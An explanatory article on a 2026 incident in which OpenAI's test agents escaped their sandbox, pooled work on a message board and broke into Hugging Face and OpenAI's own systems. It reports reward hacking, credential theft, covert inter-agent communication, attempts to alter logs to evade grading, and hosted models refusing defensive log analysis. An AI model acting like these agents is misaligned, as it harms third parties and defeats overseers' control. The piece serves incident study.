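# The OpenAI models' intrusion into Hugging Face and the founding of the Open Secure AI Alliance

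## Before July 2026: how AI models are tested for hacking ability

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI models for hacking ability when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its models' part on 21 July and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". Six days later, the chip maker Nvidia and dozens of other organisations cited the intrusion when they launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which builds and shares open security tools for AI.

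According to OpenAI, the models broke into Hugging Face only to find answers to the test they were taking, a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym.

### Agents, harnesses and sandboxes

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is an AI model that takes actions with software tools over many steps. It writes a command, reads the output and picks the next command. The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model its instructions and tools, runs the commands it writes, and limits what those commands can access. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Claude Code, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, are widely used harnesses.

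A sandbox is an isolated computer environment that should keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it gave each test run its own container, an isolated part of a computer with a command line, the programming language Python and a way to install software. Staff set limits on network access separately, and these varied with the task.

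Complete isolation is awkward because an agent working on software often needs compilers and libraries that it does not have at the start. OpenAI ran an internal service that held copies of public software packages, so that agents could install what they needed without contacting the internet directly. ExploitGym, built by an academic team, used a gateway that let agents reach a short list of addresses for packages and build tools and blocked everything else. The team restricted access to reduce security risks and to stop agents from looking up solutions on the web. Looking up solutions would be reward hacking, which means getting a good score by a route the task's designers did not intend.

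### Why laboratories reduce the guardrails

Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model or service refuse certain requests. The training changes the model itself. The filters are separate programs, often called classifiers, that check requests and answers while the service runs.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes figures that illustrate how the two layers, filters and trained refusals, overlap. Daybreak includes the company's trusted access, which gives vetted security teams a hosted model with fewer refusals. On an internal set of advanced hacking requests, the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the filters on and 2.0% with them off. A variant that OpenAI had trained to refuse less completed 95.0%. Removing the filters alone made almost no difference because the model's trained refusals still blocked most of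 these requests.

Filters can also stop a model completely. When the ExploitGym team switched OpenAI's default filters back on for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent had used any tools, and none of the remaining attempts succeeded. Without the filters, the same model solved 120 tasks. A laboratory that tested the model only with filters on would learn that they worked, but very little about what the model could do if somebody got past them.

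In *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for that family of models, OpenAI acknowledges that people will find new ways around its safeguards. The company uses capability tests to decide how strong those safeguards need to be, so it runs the tests at the highest reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities".

The results help determine a model's risk rating. Under OpenAI's scheme, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended real systems without human help. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

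This way of testing is risky. The laboratory takes its strongest model, gives it the most time to think, makes it as unlikely as possible to refuse, and then tells it to attack something. Most of the remaining protection comes from the sandbox and from the people and programs monitoring the model.

### ExploitGym

ExploitGym is a test of 898 tasks that measures whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Wang, Schiller and colleagues introduced it in the paper *ExploitGym* on 11 May 2026. Researchers at UC Berkeley, UC Santa Barbara, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and Arizona State University designed the test and its methods. Co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, arranged access to models and helped run some of the experiments.

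A harder test was needed because many of the older ones no longer distinguished between the best models, whose scores, as Epoch AI noted in June, were already close to the maximum. Several of the older tests also covered skills other than exploitation, such as reproducing a flaw or writing a fix for it. Exploitation means turning a flaw into an attack. At first, a flaw may only cause a program to crash when it receives a certain input, and an attacker has to work from that crash towards control of the machine.

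All the tasks come from real flaws that the software's makers had fixed before the team included them. Of the tasks, 520 come from 161 ordinary software projects, 185 from V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser), and 193 from the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

In each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default, the agent does not see the fix. The vulnerable program runs on a separate target, which the agent can contact repeatedly and reset. The target holds a freshly generated secret string, the "flag", that cannot be read with ordinary permissions. To read it, the agent must get the target to run code with unauthorized privileges.

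Handing in the right flag is necessary but not sufficient. A second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the first one used the assigned flaw or took a shortcut, such as an easier flaw or a published attack. The team compared two such judges with human experts on 58 attempts. One agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

For the main results, each agent had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with the model provider's filters and the target's standard defences off. The team then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on. The table gives the number of tasks out of 898.

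| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 11 | 4 | 0 |

The last column is the closest to conditions outside a laboratory, and its results are much less alarming than the headline figures. Standard defences stopped most of the attacks, but the two leading models still broke into the Linux kernel, the hardest of the three groups, in a few cases.

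Flags outnumbered successes because the models sometimes captured a flag without using the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags this way, and Claude Mythos Preview 69. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw close to the one it was studying. More rarely, it concluded that the assigned flaw was unusable and began searching the software for a new one. Wang and colleagues regard this as an important capability in its own right. Their results, published two months before the intrusion, were evidence that strong models would find another path when one was blocked, although here they did so inside the test environment.

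These scores are now out of date. On 9 July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 24.9% of ExploitGym in two hours and 33.7% in six, compared with 15.1% for GPT-5.5. The company released GPT-6 Astra in September, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 42.4%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

Comparisons across announcements need care because scores depend heavily on the test set-up. GPT-5.5's 120 successes in May come to 13.4%, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gave its score as 25.95% in June, and OpenAI reported 15.1% in July. The rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable because OpenAI reported both scores together.

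### Hugging Face and the answers to a test

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers upload for others to download or build on. The datasets include tests, which researchers generally publish so that others can run them. Reference answers and records of earlier attempts can end up there too, some of them in private storage. Hugging Face is therefore a sensible place to look early on for the answers to a published AI test.

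It is unclear whether Hugging Face held a full set of ExploitGym answers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, wrote that Hugging Face "maintains a dataset of answers for that particular test". That is hard to reconcile with the ExploitGym paper, which says that not every task had a reference solution, because the tasks are so difficult, and that complete solutions were "not broadly available". Partial answers did exist, since some of the Linux tasks came from a Google programme that supplies working attacks along with the flaws. OpenAI said more cautiously that its models "inferred" that Hugging Face potentially hosted solutions, which may have been a reasonable inference even if it was wrong.

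### Open-weight and hosted models

Many of the models on Hugging Face are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are hosted models, which users can access only through the provider's service and under its rules.

The provider of a hosted model can change it, add filters, cut off a customer or retire the model, and outsiders cannot examine the parameters. Even vetted users depend on the provider's terms. OpenAI told individual members of its trusted access programme to adopt hardware-backed login keys by 1 September or lose access to its most capable models for security work. The user's data also goes to the provider. Users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 must let the company keep their data for 30 days, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. For a company investigating a break-in, that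 data could include stolen passwords and details of its own weak points.

An open-weight model leaves most of those decisions to the user. Anyone with enough computing power, whether a security team or a criminal, can run it and keep their data on their own machines. Researchers can study its inner workings directly, although its parameters are a huge set of numbers that nobody can read like program code. Users can also retrain the model, including to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

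Where a user's data goes depends on who runs the model. Companies also offer open-weight models as online services, and using one sends data to the provider, as with any hosted model. The ExploitGym team, for example, used GLM-5.1 through its developer's service. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, reports that Hugging Face instead ran that model's successor, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, on its own machines to analyse the July attack. This choice became central to the alliance's argument for open weights in security.

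### Escapes before July

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped a sandbox before OpenAI's models did. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that the model had broken out and emailed a researcher after a simulated user told it to try.

An instructed escape of this sort shows that the model can defeat a particular barrier, but not whether it would try to do so unprompted. In an uninstructed escape, the model breaks through a barrier because it is in the way of some other task. That is evidence about the model's behaviour as well as its skill, and it is more worrying for a laboratory, whose staff may not be expecting an escape.

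The April case involved some of both. The model posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked to. Anthropic also found uninstructed cases when it reviewed several hundred thousand records from the model's training. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would shortcut its task, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only to complete the task.

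According to Nolan, OpenAI said in May that an internal model had got around its sandbox to post test results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, although it had been told to post them in an internal chat channel.

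## May to 19 July 2026: what OpenAI's models did

The GitHub case was not isolated. In May and June, agents in several of OpenAI's training runs found ways around limits on internet access and began leaving messages for one another. The fullest account of what followed is in two documents OpenAI released on 26 August 2026, the post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, check its key findings, but it decided what to publish about its own models.

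### Early signs in training

The earliest episode OpenAI describes in detail dates from 8 May. An agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent searched for a solution for a long time, then tried and failed to break through to the internet.

On 12 May, an agent in another run needed a protein data file it could not reach and left a note asking whether any other agent had it. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, and over the following weeks the notes grew into what OpenAI calls a "message board".

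On 13 May, an agent that did have permission to browse the web was looking for the same protein file. It searched Hugging Face using a user's login credential that had already been exposed publicly. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence of other activity by OpenAI's agents. The evidence indicated that they had taken over two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the activity looked like a search for weaknesses. They found no sign that it led to a breach, and neither they nor OpenAI found a link to the July intrusion. Hundreds of malicious packages had also appeared on RubyGems, a public software library, on 11 May. Kitts, Larsen and Von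 Arx (2026) attribute them to OpenAI's agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*.

By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet from runs in which OpenAI had switched off access, partly because of information on the message board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board, but the board stayed up for nearly six more weeks.

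During this period, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. One was Internal Model 1, which later carried out most of the intrusion into Hugging Face. It could therefore use the message board and the unintended internet access during some of its training.

### The outage and the restart

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the internal service that supplied them with software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

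The agents kept their control of the service for another week. Late on 4 July, their heavy use of it caused an outage.

While restoring the service, OpenAI's staff found signs of the takeover and opened a security incident on 5 July. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators and brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

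Responders treated the incident as a case of compromised software. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating with one another. The same models returned to the same test and were on the internet again within about a day.

### From the test to Hugging Face

On 8 July, an agent stuck on its ExploitGym task set up a new message board and asked for help. Other agents found the board, and some began looking for test material on Hugging Face. Each agent was a separate copy of a model with its own task and sandbox, and the board let agents from hundreds of these test runs pool their work.

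The first outside system the agents broke into was an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online. It ran CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym. An agent found the application on 9 July while searching for ExploitGym solutions, and took control of it, hoping that an earlier test run had left a solution there. The agent found nothing useful, but the agents could now work from a computer outside OpenAI. Modal's own platform was not affected. The agents also used somebody's account at another service, which OpenAI does not name, to store data and tools.

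On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the board. The next day, agents extracted internal credentials from the servers that run Hugging Face's live service, and some hours later they were running their own commands there. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access in several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. On 12 and 13 July, they copied private test data and source code. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they had run commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

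The agents divided up the work, with some looking for software flaws, others looking for credentials, and others concentrating on coordination. One agent complained on the board that another's activity was blocking its work and that requests to pause had no effect.

### Inside OpenAI's own systems

Agents were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure during the same days. On 9 July, one tried to replace the software it was supposed to attack with a version it controlled, which would have made its task trivial. OpenAI found no evidence that any test ran the replacement. On 13 July, agents again gained administrator control of the package service.

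The most serious access came on 19 July, when agents became administrators of a group of research computers and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that these included credentials for part of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. In a separate test run that day, a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. This model was from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing for release, but its final training was different.

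An alert about unusual account activity came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 17:34, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents developed a working attack and solved the exercise they had been assigned. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

OpenAI considers the activity inside its own systems separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. But that activity prompted the investigation, and on 20 July the company connected the two.

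### The roles of the two models

Internal Model 1 is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained it, among other things, to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it. Agents running on this model found the Hugging Face credentials, made the first break-in and carried out the main part of the intrusion, including the theft of source code.

GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller role. One of its agents repeated a method that had already worked and ran code on another Hugging Face server, but Hugging Face's access controls stopped it from getting much further. Others copied small amounts of private data, in one case ten rows of a dataset for testing models. These agents ran without the filters that OpenAI applies to the commercial version. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review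 by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. They counted about 1,200 agents using the message board from 7 to 13 July and 700 joining the attack on Hugging Face, and attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an early article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites an unnamed Bloomberg source who said that a third, partially trained model had taken part. OpenAI's August account includes a third model only in the events of 19 July inside the company.

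### Why the agents looked for answers elsewhere

OpenAI's explanation is reward hacking, and the strongest evidence for it is which tasks the agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI checked its own results and found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. On average, an unsolved task came up nearly 50 times as often as a solved one.

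Agents could finish a solvable task and stop, but they rarely gave up on an apparently impossible one. OpenAI had allowed some of the agents to reason for far longer than its products do. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the board.

OpenAI points to training to explain why the agents, faced with a difficult task, turned to other people's computers instead of handing in a wrong answer. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the part of the system that held the original, copied it and received a reward. Another task required a post on a mock social media site to show a particular update time, but the site had no way of setting one. The agent took control of the machine running the site and changed the time there, which also earned a reward.

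OpenAI then reviewed the models' chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. It found that this sort of probing had become more common over one of the training runs that produced Internal Model 1. The more serious kinds of forbidden communication, such as passing data to other agents, had also become more common over that run. OpenAI believes the communication grew out of legitimate training in teamwork, where sharing information with other agents is useful.

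The company found these trends afterwards, when it knew what to look for, and it is cautious about how much they explain, but they fit what happened in May. Agents facing impossible training tasks tried forbidden routes, some worked, and training then made the behaviour more likely.

### Answers they already had

Most of the agents did not need Hugging Face's data to get a good score, because they had already worked out the correct flags from public material about the test. OpenAI found that in many cases agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had obtained the right answer.

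They did so because they had read the ExploitGym paper and knew about the second AI agent that looks for shortcuts. They reasoned that a flag obtained by cheating would fail this check, so they kept looking for a full solution, or for information about the grading that would help them pass off the cheat as real work.

OpenAI's internal version of the test had no such check. It graded only the flag, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. The rule meant to catch cheating had led them to cheat more, but the extra effort brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

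This finding corrects some of the first reports. In July, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the models had obtained information that helped them score higher. The finding also exposes a weakness in the test as OpenAI ran it. A grader that accepts any correct flag cannot distinguish an agent that hacked the assigned program from one that looked up the answer, so its scores are a poorer guide for setting safeguards.

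Some agents also tried to erase or alter the records of their actions so that the automated grader would not detect the cheating. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on. The company found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

### Agents that objected

Some agents that found the message board refused to join in. One read about the access that others had gained at Hugging Face, called it "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another called the activity infrastructure hacking and left. One agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but raised the ethical problem itself and invited the others to veto the idea. Another agent vetoed it. A few agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

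Other agents had doubts but continued. One noted that the attack on Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised and possibly outside the scope of its task, then carried on because of the goal. Another held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover real infrastructure. A different agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as permission, which the other had no authority to give.

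OpenAI does not say how many agents refused. The examples show that the models could at least sometimes recognise the limits of their task, but that this recognition was easily overridden. Individual refusals also did little to protect Hugging Face while hundreds of other agents continued.

### Was it an escape?

Booth reported that observers saw the incident as the first real-world case of an AI system escaping its developer's control. "Escape" is technically accurate, since the sandbox failed to contain the agents. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that the environment was never truly sealed because it allowed a connection to a package-download service. That is a fair criticism of the sandbox, but the agents still had to break through several of OpenAI's controls to get out.

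The word can also suggest that the models wanted to be free, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence of that. It describes no agent copying its own model to an outside computer or resisting a shutdown. The agents mostly looked for test answers, information about the grading, and credentials that would get them closer to either. In its first statement, OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on the test. A model's chain of thought is an imperfect guide to why it acts, but here it largely matches what the agents did.

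Some of the models stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, so "hyperfocused" does not quite describe all of them. One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original exercise. Such access is useful for almost any goal, which makes the behaviour worrying even in a model whose original goal was only to pass a test.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* emphasises the role of people, who trained the models to find security weaknesses, gave them a hacking test and removed safeguards. It therefore rejects the idea that the models were completely uncontrollable. This is a good argument about who is responsible, but it is less convincing as a description of the models' behaviour, because nobody told them to attack Hugging Face and some of them wrote that they had no permission to do so. The evidence that the agents acted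 beyond their task is much clearer than the evidence that they sought freedom. OpenAI's own view moved in this direction. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and later as the result of models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", where "misaligned" means contrary to what the developer intended.

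### The missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before July. The team that saw the message board in late May had seen the two behaviours that mattered most, communication between agents and forbidden internet access. Yet the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know how important the communication was. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It accepted slightly more blame in the accompanying post, where it wrote "should have".

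Wiedermann-Moeller told Reuters that catching the activity of 13 May might have prevented the July intrusion, and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called it a "clear warning sign". No evidence links the May activity to the intrusion, so it is hard to know whether an investigation would have led OpenAI to the later problem. But an investigation would have given the company an early example of its agents using other people's accounts to complete a task. Two people cited by Claims Journal said OpenAI's employees learned that their AI was responsible in the RubyGems case only after the Nightingale Collective had found it.

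OpenAI staff were also used to escapes, which made them seem less alarming. An employee who spoke anonymously to Booth said related incidents had happened "for a while". Models had broken out of sandboxes before, and staff had tried to patch the holes each time. The employee also said that OpenAI did not, by default, monitor the system it used to evaluate models.

OpenAI had programs that read models' chains of thought and flagged dangerous behaviour, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, since many agents described what they were doing in plain words, but by then OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert also might not have prevented the breach. The 27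 June alert had led staff to both the ExploitGym run and the message board, and they let the run continue.

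## 16 July 2026: Hugging Face reports an attack by an unknown AI

Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, three days after shutting the agents out. It did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI had not yet connected its tests to the break-in, and its ExploitGym runs continued for another three days.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack on part of the company's live service, "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The attacker entered through the software that processes uploaded datasets, collected credentials and spread through several internal groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face saw many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. It thought the attacker's tools were based on a harness for security research.

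Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind the attack. It suggested either a hosted model with its guardrails bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, and did not mention the possibility of a laboratory's own test. On 20 July its chief executive, Clem Delangue, still seemed to assume that people had started the attack. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that his company had probably caught it "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". A day later, after OpenAI had come forward, Delangue said Hugging Face had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*, though the company had not mentioned this suspicion on 16 July.

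Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Booth writes that the company went to local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Reuters reported that it had also told the FBI. Forlini (2026) writes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that at the end of July it was still unclear whether or when the company had done so. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

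### Detection and containment

Hugging Face uses language models to separate real warnings from routine noise in its security records. It credited this system with spotting the intrusion by connecting several signals. Staff then closed the route the attacker had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. They also began replacing other credentials as a precaution, and the company advised users to replace their access tokens too.

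One of the repairs suggests that detection had not worked entirely well. The agents had entered Hugging Face's live systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company said it had since improved its alerts so that a serious warning would reach a member of staff within minutes, "any day of the week".

Hugging Face was more open about this in its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July. According to ZenML's summary of that report, *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), an AI security agent connected the signals but did not rate them as urgent, so it did not alert the staff on call. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the signals were never connected while the attack was under way. In both summaries, the system underrated the danger. The agents had about two and a half days inside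 Hugging Face before staff cut their access.

In the later report, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. These were only the actions it could recover, partly from logs on the outside computer the agents had used as a base. According to noze's daily figures, about 4,900 of them date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents got into Hugging Face. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions.

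Most of the agents' actions failed. In its first disclosure in July, Hugging Face wrote of separating real damage from "decoy activity", which implies an attacker trying to mislead investigators. The later report explains much of the noise more simply, as thousands of failed attempts by the agents. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's view that the weaknesses were familiar and that a capable human attacker could have found them too. The difference was the number of attempts, which hid the successful route among the failures.

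### What the agents reached

On 16 July, Hugging Face confirmed that the attacker had accessed "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials used by its services. It had found no tampering with the public models, datasets or Spaces (the applications that users run on its site). It had also checked the software packages it publishes and found them clean. It was still working out whether the attack had affected customer or partner data.

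The later accounts fill in much of this. The table compares the first disclosure with OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and with Hugging Face's longer report, as noze and Dubach summarise it in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| | Hugging Face, 16 July | Hugging Face, 27 July, with later corrections | OpenAI, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal data | A limited set of datasets | One internal database, with no sign of changes or bulk copying | "Limited internal data" |
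| Customer data | Still under review | Five datasets, and records of search queries | Rows from private datasets and private archives, including a 731 MB file from a user's account |
| Credentials | Several | Service credentials and other secrets, including one stored object with 136 keys | Credentials for the private network, cloud services, code repositories and staff messaging |
| Source code | Not mentioned | A small set of repositories, with permission to make changes | Four private repositories downloaded |
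| Published software | Clean | No unauthorised change released | No change merged or released |

The figure of five datasets covers only customer content, as Dubach points out. The agents also reached Hugging Face's own database, secrets, machines and code. Hugging Face counted the five datasets as customer content, so noze is wrong to conclude that the review found no effect on customer data.

Hugging Face also changed its description of what those datasets held. It first called them a set of "ExploitGym/CyberGym challenge solutions" (quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). On 30 July it weakened this, saying that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the two tests and their solutions (quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI had been more definite on 21 July, when it said its models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's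 production database. The corrected wording is safer because it leaves open whether the agents found any complete answers to ExploitGym.

The two companies' accounts of the private data are broadly compatible. The largest file OpenAI describes, at 731 MB, was CyberGym material, so it could well have come from one of the five datasets. Its size does not contradict Hugging Face's finding about bulk copying, which concerned the internal database. OpenAI does not say whether the ten rows that GPT-5.6 Sol's agents read from a dataset for testing models also came from one of the five datasets.

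OpenAI's report adds that the agents moved some of the private data through public pages on Hugging Face, where other agents could collect it. They had encrypted at least one archive of this data, a 16 MB file, which would have limited what strangers could read.

The companies' accounts of the source code seem to conflict. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its code or to the automated processes that build it. OpenAI says that on 13 July the agents modified a private repository and proposed a change, which set off an automated process that contacted an outside address. The proposal was then closed and the modified copy deleted. Hugging Face was most likely describing what remained in its code afterwards. Both companies say that no altered software reached users.

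Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stores of credentials and keys, according to Dubach. The agents also showed some restraint. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the report, told Forlini that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result. He thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This fits OpenAI's conclusion that the agents were after test answers. Hugging Face still had to replace its credentials and rebuild its core systems.

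### The hosted models refuse

Hugging Face's account of its investigation drew at least as much attention as the break-in. SANS, which trains security professionals, told its readers that the trouble with the response mattered more than the breach. The alliance later based much of its case on this episode.

Hugging Face wanted AI agents to go through the full record of the attack to find out what the attacker had done. It first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' guardrails blocked its requests, which included large amounts of real attack material, such as the commands and malicious code. Hugging Face said the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

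An investigator needs to know what a piece of malicious code does, and so does someone who wants to reuse it. Both can make exactly the same request, so a filter that sees only the code and the request has little basis for telling them apart. noze reports that the models treated analysing an attack the same way as launching one.

Hugging Face did not name the models in its July disclosure. In the longer report, it identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable and said, as Forlini quotes it, that they "refused a large part of that work". This is a little milder than the first account, which said the attempt "did not work". When Fable 5's filters detect a cybersecurity request, they pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, as Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* explains. Anthropic had designed Fable 5 this way to soften such refusals, but it helps little if Opus also refuses.

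It is unclear whether models from companies other than Anthropic refused. On 16 July Hugging Face wrote of "providers" in the plural, but the summaries of its later report name only Anthropic's models. The summaries also do not show how many requests failed, or whether the filters or the models' own training stopped them.

### GLM-5.2 takes over

Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in mid-June. Forlini cites a Business Insider report that put the model on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Hugging Face ran a compressed version on its own machines and used agents based on it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events.

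The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from failed attempts. The company said this let it "do in hours what would usually take days".

The most concrete evidence that GLM-5.2 was useful is that it helped investigators find more of the stolen secrets. The attacking agents had scrambled much of the data they collected, so an ordinary search of the logs missed most of it. With GLM-5.2's help, investigators worked out the scrambling method, recovered the key, and found about four times as many secrets as they had in the first search. This mattered because a company may leave a stolen credential working if it doesn't know about the theft, although Hugging Face also replaced credentials in systems the agents had not directly accessed.

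By running the model itself, Hugging Face also kept the attack data, including the credentials in it, on its own systems. If investigators had used one of OpenAI's hosted models, they would have unknowingly sent those credentials to the company whose agents had stolen them.

The episode is good evidence that GLM-5.2 could do this job and that the refusals got in the way. It is weaker evidence of how much time AI saved, because that figure is Hugging Face's own estimate. The estimate also compares AI with the usual pace of such work, not GLM-5.2 with a hosted model that agreed to help, which might have been just as fast or faster.

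There is also no sign that the refusals gave the attackers more time. The full record ran to the end of the attack, so its analysis must have finished after the agents lost their access. Delangue was right that tools that refuse to work during "an active incident" are dangerous, but these refusals seem mainly to have delayed the investigation. That delay still matters, because stolen credentials remain useful until somebody cancels them.

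### The advice and its limits

Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and check a capable model they could run themselves, and to have it ready before an incident. On 20 July its staff turned this advice into a manual, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026). Companies that already own powerful AI hardware can follow the advice more easily. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be "enough" for organisations without such hardware.

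Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, rejected the obvious alternative of vetted access to a hosted model as too slow. In a post quoted by Carrier Management (2026), he argued that defenders under attack need strong tools "within hours or even minutes" and should not have to fill in an application first. This is a fair objection to applying during an attack, but it is less convincing against applying beforehand, since Hugging Face's own advice also depends on preparation. The stronger arguments for an open-weight model are that its provider cannot withdraw it and does not receive the data.

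No one knows whether vetted access would have worked in July, because OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme only after the intrusion. OpenAI's tests of the model it had trained to refuse less suggest that such a model would probably have agreed to read the attack records. Those tests do not cover Anthropic's models, which were the ones that refused.

Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and said it was passing its findings to the providers. But David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do, and that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". Delangue told Forlini that open models, on which his business depends, let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission".

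The providers had their own reasons for caution. In June the same administration had used export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that somebody had bypassed Fable's guardrails on hacking. This put Anthropic under pressure to strengthen those guardrails, weeks before they stopped Hugging Face from studying the attack.

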